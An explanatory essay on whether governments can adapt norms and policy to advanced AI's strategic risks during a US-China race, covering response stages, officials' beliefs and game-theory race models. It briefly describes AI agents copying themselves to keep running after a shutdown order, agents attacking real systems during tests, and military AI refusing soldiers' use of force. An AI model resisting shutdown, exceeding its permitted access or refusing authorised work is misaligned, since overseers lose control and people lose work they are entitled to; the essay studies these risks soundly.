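# Will Governments Adapt Norms and Policy to the Strategic Risks of Advanced AI During a Race?

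## What would count as governments adapting in time?

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, uses "general-purpose" for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 frontier models work as agents, carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for generations. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

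An AI race is a competition in which states or firms gain by being first and fear the consequences of being second. The United States and China are the main rivals among states. Among firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and the best Chinese developers follow some months behind. American officials openly say they are racing. In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order making it policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The plan that followed in July is titled *Winning the AI Race* (House Science Committee, 2026).

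### The dangers

A strategic risk is a danger to the security of states or to human control. Most discussion concerns four of them.

- One state could gain a decisive advantage. Its AI systems might, for example, locate all of a rival's missile submarines, so that the rival could no longer threaten to retaliate.
- Fear of that outcome could cause a preventive war. A government that thinks its rival is months from such a breakthrough might bomb the rival's data centres. This would be a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability.
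- Dangerous capabilities could spread. A handful of people with little training might use a downloaded model to make a pathogen.
- Operators could lose control, which happens when AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. Agents that run a company's computers might copy themselves elsewhere and carry on after the company orders them to shut down.

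Experts disagree about how likely these are. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, collects several opposing views. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that AI will ever allow a safe first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could not rehearse it in the real world and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its networks. He worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. On loss of control, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of the scenarios as weak, but still recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

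A government could reasonably count as adapting if it takes each risk seriously enough to investigate it and changes its conduct when the evidence changes. Experts disagree so much about which dangers are greatest that it would be unfair to also require a government to accept one camp's ranking.

### Norms and policies

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which may bind people without being law. One example is the expectation that humans, not machines, decide on major military action. A general who handed that decision to a program would shock other officers even if no law forbade it. A policy is a measure that an authority adopts and can withdraw, such as a licence required to train a very large model, or an export control on selling advanced chips to a rival state.

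Policies can change much faster than norms. A president can sign an export control quickly, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Norms tend to form slowly, and historians may struggle to date them, but they can outlast the officials who first held them. Governments probably need both. They are likely to add exemptions to a licensing rule as soon as a rival seems to be pulling ahead, unless a norm supports the rule. They also need policy to make someone responsible for checking that the norm is followed.

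### Five steps of response

Government responses to a strategic risk fall into five steps, ordered roughly from least to most demanding: recognizing the risk, building the capacity to measure it, adopting binding rules at home, exercising restraint that requires sacrifice, and sharing verified limits with rivals.

Recognition means that the responsible officials understand a specific danger. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (The White House, 2023) describes AI as holding potential for "both promise and peril" and lists risks to national security alongside fraud, bias and lost jobs. This is recognition, though rather general. An intelligence assessment or defence plan that explained how AI could endanger the state would be stronger evidence, particularly if officials said the same in private as in speeches.

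A government can measure a risk when its own staff can test a frontier model and learn something the developer has not told them. The remit of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. In June 2026 Trump signed a further order, which The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents mainly as a cyber defence measure. The order relies on developers to volunteer their models for government tests before release, as Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* points out. Voluntary access counts as capacity to measure,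 but a firm could withdraw it just when the results mattered most. The signs of this capacity are expert staff, access before release, and findings that reach someone with the power to act on them. However, CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a model behaves in use.

A domestic rule is binding if a firm that ignores it faces a penalty. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 commentary from the British institute BISI, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers under the Act. Many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law, as CADE reports. Evidence that a rule binds would be a regulator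 opening a case or a developer delaying a release because the law required it, since a statute alone shows only that legislators acted. A federal override, meaning a national law that cancels state AI laws, would leave the United States with fewer binding rules unless Congress replaced the cancelled laws.

Restraint here means that a government gives up something it wants. For example, a defence ministry might refuse to field a useful AI system that had failed a safety test, even though a rival was fielding a similar one. Export controls don't qualify, because they aim to put most of the burden on the rival, and a state that cared only about winning would adopt them too. How much restraint to expect depends partly on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or a stag hunt, in which each side does best by showing restraint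 if it trusts the other to do the same. The evidence would be a visible sacrifice, such as a programme that officials cancelled because of the risk and not to save money.

The most demanding step is for rivals to agree on shared limits and verify that each side is keeping them. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for some nuclear missiles when they admitted each other's inspectors. By September 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but not to any limits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why AI would be harder to inspect than missiles were. Nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Good evidence that governments had taken this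 step would be a written limit, a method likely to catch cheating, and at least one completed inspection.

A government can skip steps. It can also go back down, as the US did when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. And it can act badly at any step, for instance by passing a strict licensing law that covers the wrong models.

### Response time and arrival time

A government responds "in time" if it responds before the dangerous capability arrives. If we measure both durations from the first credible warning, the margin is the time the capability takes to arrive minus the time the government takes to respond.

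Suppose scientists credibly warn in 2030 of a danger that domestic law can contain. The dates below are invented.

| | Recognition | Capacity to measure | Binding rules in force | Capability arrives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 5 years early |
| Fast technology | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2034 | 6 years late |

The government behaves the same way in both rows and needs ten years. With the slow technology, it has five years to find and close the loopholes in its rules. With the fast one, the capability arrives two years after officials understand the danger, and they still cannot test for it. So even if history showed that governments usually take a decade to control a new weapon, we would also need to estimate how fast AI is moving to judge whether they will control it in time.

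Real cases are more complicated, partly because the two durations affect each other. Racing brings the capability closer, while restraint that requires sacrifice delays it and gives the slower parts of government a chance to catch up. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident that reveals a larger danger but falls short of catastrophe, may speed up the response.

How far a government must go also depends on the risk. Binding rules at home might do a lot to control a careless domestic developer, but they would do little to reassure a rival that feared a decisive advantage. Reassuring that rival may require verified limits. Its fear can also bring the deadline forward. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A rival could therefore launch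 a preventive attack well before the capability exists, or over a capability that never arrives. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safe make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

Nobody knows the arrival dates. Writing in the same volume in 2025, Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told senators in September 2026 that Congress had about a year to act. A response that takes ten years would be about nine years late if Hinton is right, but just in time if Congress actually has about ten years.

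Acting immediately also carries risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. I would put more weight on the risk of waiting where the harm is irreversible, since a legislature can repeal a bad rule.

### Why official words are weak evidence

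Recognition is the easiest step to fake or misread, because most of the evidence for it is words. The American government gave an unusually clear example in September 2026, when it renamed AI.

Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence". He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then ran a social media poll in which the new name beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of the vote, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week after the speech, he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to use the new name, or "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

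The order changed the government's term for AI but not which systems the term covers. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that "SI" takes the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives defined by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films would seem to fit. Trump's order of January 2025 had used the same provision to define "artificial intelligence". Existing statutes, regulations and contracts kept the old term, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

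An official text can therefore be full of "super intelligence" without expressing any view about superintelligence. A count of the phrase in federal documents would rise steeply that autumn, but the rise would not show that recognition had grown. The two terms are easy to confuse. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026), an article for privacy professionals, carefully explains the legal position, yet the summary printed above it writes the term as "superintelligence". In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, but the name is no evidence that its members expect machines to surpass people. The White House calls its talks with Beijing the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"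 dialogue amid AI tensions*, while the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Officials' statements around the new name are more informative. Stan reported that at the United Nations Trump promised to encourage the technology, rejected global control of it and, in one outlet's account, declared that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the order Vice President JD Vance spoke of working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Kratsios had told the Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, but had also pointed to American work on testing models. Together, these statements suggest that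 the government saw very high stakes in the race, had some interest in measuring the risks, and was not inclined to bind its own companies.

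## Can officials be expected to see the danger early enough?

Whether officials recognise a danger in time depends mostly on how early the warning signs appear and how clear they are. Pessimists expect the signs to come late, be ambiguous or be known only inside companies. Optimists reply that people usually react to a disaster they can see coming. Other writers think superintelligence is the wrong danger to look for, so a government may be right not to plan for it.

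### Reasons to expect officials to be late

A well-known argument from 2017 holds that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students reacted 75% of the time when alone but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. The students could all see the smoke, but nobody wanted to look foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too.

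On this argument, AI progress produces warning signs but never an unmistakable alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a sustained chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one in 1942. People can also explain away each milestone afterwards. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a sceptic could conclude that chess was easier than it had looked.

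The argument seems about half right so far. AI systems now prove famous conjectures, but experts still disagree about what that implies, so no single event has settled the matter. Embarrassment, however, has been a weaker barrier than the argument suggests. In September 2024, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians and asking them to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), one of its campaigners recalls that the first MPs and staffers to see the draft said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Each signature presumably made the next one less awkward, and no decisive event was needed first.

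A second reason for doubt is that developers know things officials don't. Before Fermi's reactor started up in a Chicago squash court, almost nobody outside the project knew how close it was to working. Congress hears about AI largely from the firms that build it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Officials and companies may then each leave the problem to the other. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) reports that policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix things. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from committed campaigners,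 but a danger could plausibly become nobody's responsibility in this way.

Congress may also be short of people who can judge what the firms tell it. Noveck (2025) told a House committee in December 2025 that committee staffs were roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Those figures cover staff of every kind, so they don't show how many understand machine learning. British MPs often have teams of two to five people to handle every subject, according to the ControlAI campaigner. Thin staffing probably delays recognition more when the evidence is technical, such as an odd result in a safety test, than when it is obvious to a layperson, such as a hacked agency.

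Elections make this worse, because politicians attend to what voters already notice. The ControlAI campaigner says superintelligence can feel overwhelming and distant to an MP, unlike a bus service that fails to get constituents to work. Money can also discourage politicians from speaking up. According to the campaigner, technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million before the 2026 American midterm elections to unseat politicians they thought did not support AI development enough.

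However, short electoral horizons only explain neglect of dangers that lie several elections away. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed American national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and most expected systems resembling AGI by 2032. A senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. A senator who believed the practitioners would therefore expect the danger to arrive within that term and have selfish reasons to care about it.

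Even a well-informed official with no election to fight would face a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, already provides a small example in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an audit of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language items from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A developer could easily have filtered out the sites at the start, when there was little reason to bother. Blocking them now doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, and only expensive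 retraining can remove the propaganda.

Collingridge's dilemma is more severe for downloadable models than for technologies that spread slowly or that their owners can switch off centrally, because nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that might mean starting with duties to test models and report accidents, which a government can tighten or drop as it learns.

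### Reasons to expect them to react

In *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser set out a short, three-step argument for confidence. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He did not endorse the argument, and he credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman.

1. AI will probably give visible signals before it becomes dangerous. Performance in fields such as vision and speech has mostly improved smoothly, and AI should pass human-level benchmarks more and more often as general AI approaches.
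2. Leaders who see the signals will probably take safety measures. They did so for asteroids. Self-interest should also help more than it does with climate change, since an AI disaster would hit the decision-makers and their own countries.
3. The measures will probably work. Leaders can find good advisers with simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and researchers can use early AI systems to make later ones safe.

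Muehlhauser objected to each step. He put the chance that AI arrives without visible signals above 10%, pointed out that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and thought that whatever they did would likely fall short. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not". He also asked for research on historical parallels, including nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and the 2008 financial crisis.

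One reason to doubt the argument is that it needs all three steps, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 90% chance of visible signals, a 70% chance that leaders then act, and a 70% chance that their measures then work. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the world might also get through by luck, but someone could therefore find each step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

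The first step has held up best since 2013. Public benchmarks have tracked the rise in AI capabilities, and the incidents of 2026 put some of the dangers in the news. The argument now depends more on the second step, whether leaders act on what they see.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert gave a reason for hope on this question in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean predicting disaster by wrongly assuming that people will not react as it approaches. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Schubert thinks forecasters make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. They also, he says, confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says flatly that disaster is coming gets more attention than someone who says it is coming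 unless people act. If the prediction leads people to prevent the disaster, it turns out false.

Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. He thinks this is more likely when a catastrophe arrives too fast, when it is hard to observe, when voters have more immediate concerns, when conflict or free-riding hinders a response, or when the problem proves technically harder than people expected. He lists AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe.

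One of Schubert's success stories is the "Y2K" bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Everyone knew the deadline years ahead, engineers could demonstrate the fault on any affected machine, and a firm that fixed its own computers got most of the benefit. With AI, nobody knows the date, experts disagree about the danger, and a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. One reader of Schubert's post also noted that a fair test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to gather. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a good reason to discount predictions that governments will stay passive for decades, but it is much less reassuring about a danger that arrives a year or two after it becomes obvious.

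### Could superintelligence be the wrong thing to look for?

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) disputes an assumption behind the arguments so far, that a wise government would be preparing for superintelligence. It appeared just as leaders such as the British prime minister Rishi Sunak were starting to use the word. O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, worried that speculative systems would draw attention away from existing harms. The voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies applied only to models more powerful than those available at the time, so they imposed few requirements on the products the companies were already selling. He also feared that belief in superintelligence would justify burdensome measures, such as training licences that small firms could not easily get,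 and expected it to move decisions into security forums like the G7, where civil rights groups have no seat.

Part of his case now looks weaker. He doubted that simply adding data and computing power would keep improving AI, credited AI's scientific discoveries to the people who had set up the problems, and used self-driving cars as an example of investment that had yet to pay off. AI systems have since proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call self-driving cars safer than human drivers. But his worry about attention doesn't depend on those claims. If an MP's three staff spend a month on superintelligence, they can't spend that month on fraud or privacy.

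Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had set out a more general version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI can be normal in their sense and still transform society. They expect the transformation to take decades, because firms have to turn new methods into products and people then have to change how they work. They think that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Instead, they want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them.

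Their November 2026 article with Rishi Bommasani leans a little further towards preparing for surprises. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat today's institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, the first group predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make the trials faster.

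They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan regular tests to get early warning of it. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. A government that followed their advice would have no plan for superintelligence, but it would measure progress toward automating AI research, which is the trend most likely to prove it wrong. Their advice doesn't support having no plan without also measuring that progress.

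The normal-technology argument is strongest for dangers that depend on slow institutions adopting AI. An army gains little from a capable model until its people can use it, and practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw workforce literacy, data systems and slow purchasing as the main limits on military AI. Other dangers don't need wide adoption, such as a pathogen made with a downloaded model, or the AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026 during their developers' own tests. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives officials no extra time to deal with these dangers.

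### What officials believe

Evidence about officials' beliefs is thin, and most of it is American. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used one language model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. About 20 members, or roughly 4% of the 535 seats, took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between left and right. The search found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members.

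Members who took AGI seriously often wanted to build it first. The author profiles 21 members and describes seven of them as worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. The author also admits that the scores are noisy. One of the 21 is quoted as saying only that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, and someone who sees AI as a normal technology could agree with that. A member who says nothing in public may still be concerned in private.

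Congressional hearings have mixed concern about rogue AI with concern about China. In June 2025, Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China: one for commercial dominance, which people understood, and one to superintelligence, which got less attention because it was unprecedented. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that an AI policy adviser said that same month that Congress generally did not seem to believe companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

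By April 2026 the worry had spread to at least one other group of lawmakers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a roundtable where the mood turned "existential", though the specific fears varied. They included federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, AI-made pornography of real people, and military systems that refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use force.

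ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. That is fewer than one in ten, since Parliament has 650 MPs and several hundred peers. ControlAI's campaigners sought these lawmakers out and wrote the statement for them, so the figure is better evidence that briefings can change minds than of what Parliament as a whole believes. Eleven MPs from three parties went further and sponsored an amendment, described in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, that would require a minister to report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence.

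Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often members of any parliament mention superintelligence. Surveys of policy staff tend to cover other topics, such as who should regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides want a mix of federal and state rules on AI, but that figure doesn't measure how dangerous they think AI is.

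The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the best evidence on beliefs about danger. Their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, invited 350 people and received 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the American government. The results below come from their report, except the 40% figure and the definition of a catastrophe, which come from the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

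| Belief | Result |
|---|---|
| AGI-like systems will exist by 2032 | 63% of respondents |
| AGI-like systems will exist by 2035 | 80% |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| At least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe (10 million or more deaths) by 2050 | 40% |
| At least a 10% chance of the same | About 25% |
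| The risk of catastrophe is at or above the level I find acceptable | 61% of those who answered both questions |

These are high numbers for a group with so much government experience. But the researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks, and more than 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The project was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. A random sample of military officers and budget officials would probably be less worried.

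Many respondents must also have taken "AI operating outside human control" to mean something short of catastrophe. The median respondent gave it a one-in-three chance within a decade, yet only about a quarter gave even a 10% chance to a catastrophe by 2050. Respondents recognised a danger to human control but worried more about adversaries misusing AI, which 72% ranked among their top three threats to national security, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

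The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of that summer's best-known incident, so the respondents were worried even without that warning. They had less faith in the government's ability to respond. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. They also said clearly that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control.

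## Why might a government that sees the danger keep racing?

A government can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still decide to race. Some members of Congress who take AGI seriously already reason this way, because they worry most about China getting it first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when their reasoning is sound. That depends mostly on how dangerous the race is and what each government expects the other to do.

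### A race between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards a powerful AI system or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower development and get 50 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is also worth 50 on average. If there is a disaster, such as a loss of control, each state loses 100, whoever causes it. The numbers are invented.

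If the chance of disaster is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do, a state that races alone gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If both race, each gets 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. A state that holds back while its rival races loses the prize and still faces the 10% risk, so it gets −10.

| One state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | −10 |
| Race | 80 | 20 |

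Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and get 20 each, although they could have had 50 each if both held back. Both governments see the danger, but each accepts a 20% chance of disaster because holding back would only cut it to 10% and would hand the prize to the rival.

Now suppose the race is more dangerous, with a 30% chance of disaster for one racer and 40% for two.

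| One state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | −30 |
| Race | 40 | −10 |

A government still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to hold back if its rival holds back. This is a stag hunt, a name that Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes from a story by Rousseau. In the story, hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry.

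The switch between the two games comes when the chance of disaster is 25%. A lone racer who faces a chance *p* of disaster has an expected payoff of 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. This is more than the 50 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 0.25.

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so governments act on their estimates. If both governments came to think that a lone racer ran a 30% risk rather than 10%, the game would change even with the same technology. Both have to change their minds, though. If Washington believes 30% and Beijing believes 10%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race too. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that rivals may interpret the same uncertainty very differently, and that even planners, analysts and scientists within one government do so.

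Once both governments see the danger, the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. If the risk is 30% when one state races and 40% when both do, holding back is the better choice only for a state that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will do the same. (If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 50*q* − 30(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 40*q* − 10(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 2/3.) The next table gives the threshold for other levels of danger, assuming that the second racer always adds ten percentage points.

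| Chance of disaster with one racer / two racers | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | No confidence is enough |
| 30% / 40% | 67% |
| 40% / 50% | 33% |
| 50% / 60% | 17% |
| 75% / 85% | None needed |

So a government that learns the race is more dangerous than it thought also needs less trust to stop. But it needs more trust if it dreads losing. If losing were as bad as disaster, at −100, the 67% in the second row would rise to 86%. The 25% threshold would not change, because a lone racer cannot lose.

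These results depend on the generous assumptions that mutual restraint carries no risk and that each state makes a single choice between racing and stopping. Real developers can also choose how carefully they race.

### How much safety will racers give up?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice. Their race works as follows.

1. Chance gives each team a level of capability, anywhere from 0 up to a maximum that they call μ.
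2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level.
3. The team with the highest score builds the AI. It works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing one.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

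Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. In the easiest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

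The surprising result concerns information. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if that capability is low, and a weak team will rarely win unless every other team is weak too. When all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that, as an exception, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a great deal.

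This finding applies only to information about *capability*, because the teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous each safety level is. The finding gives governments a reason to be careful about publishing how close the race is, but no reason to avoid testing AI systems for dangers. In the two-state game, a convincing test could move both sides past the 25% threshold.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

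In their version, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect is stronger only when the race is very decisive. In the example they plot, public information is the riskier kind when *m* is above 6 and the safer kind when it is below. As in the earlier model, a state is safest when it knows neither its own capability nor its rival's, but states rarely stay that ignorant for long.

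Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of how both effects might work. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. In 1957, by contrast, the Soviet Union showed its progress publicly by launching the satellite Sputnik. The United States, which was close behind, sped up and launched its own satellite within four months. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases aren't much of a test of it.

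Rival AI developers can follow one another's progress on public benchmarks, so the AI race is closer to the public case. How dangerous that is depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. People who think AI is a normal technology expect such a lead to matter little, while those who expect AI to automate AI research think it could be decisive. A government that adopts the second view sees a bigger danger but also has a stronger motive to cut corners on safety.

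In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's safety level counts, as it would if both sides ran risky tests during the race. They found that the more it counted, the more dangerous the race became. A state that improves its own safety gets only part of the benefit if its rival can still cause the disaster. This version seems closer to AI, since the agents that attacked real systems in 2026 did so during tests, before anyone had won the race.

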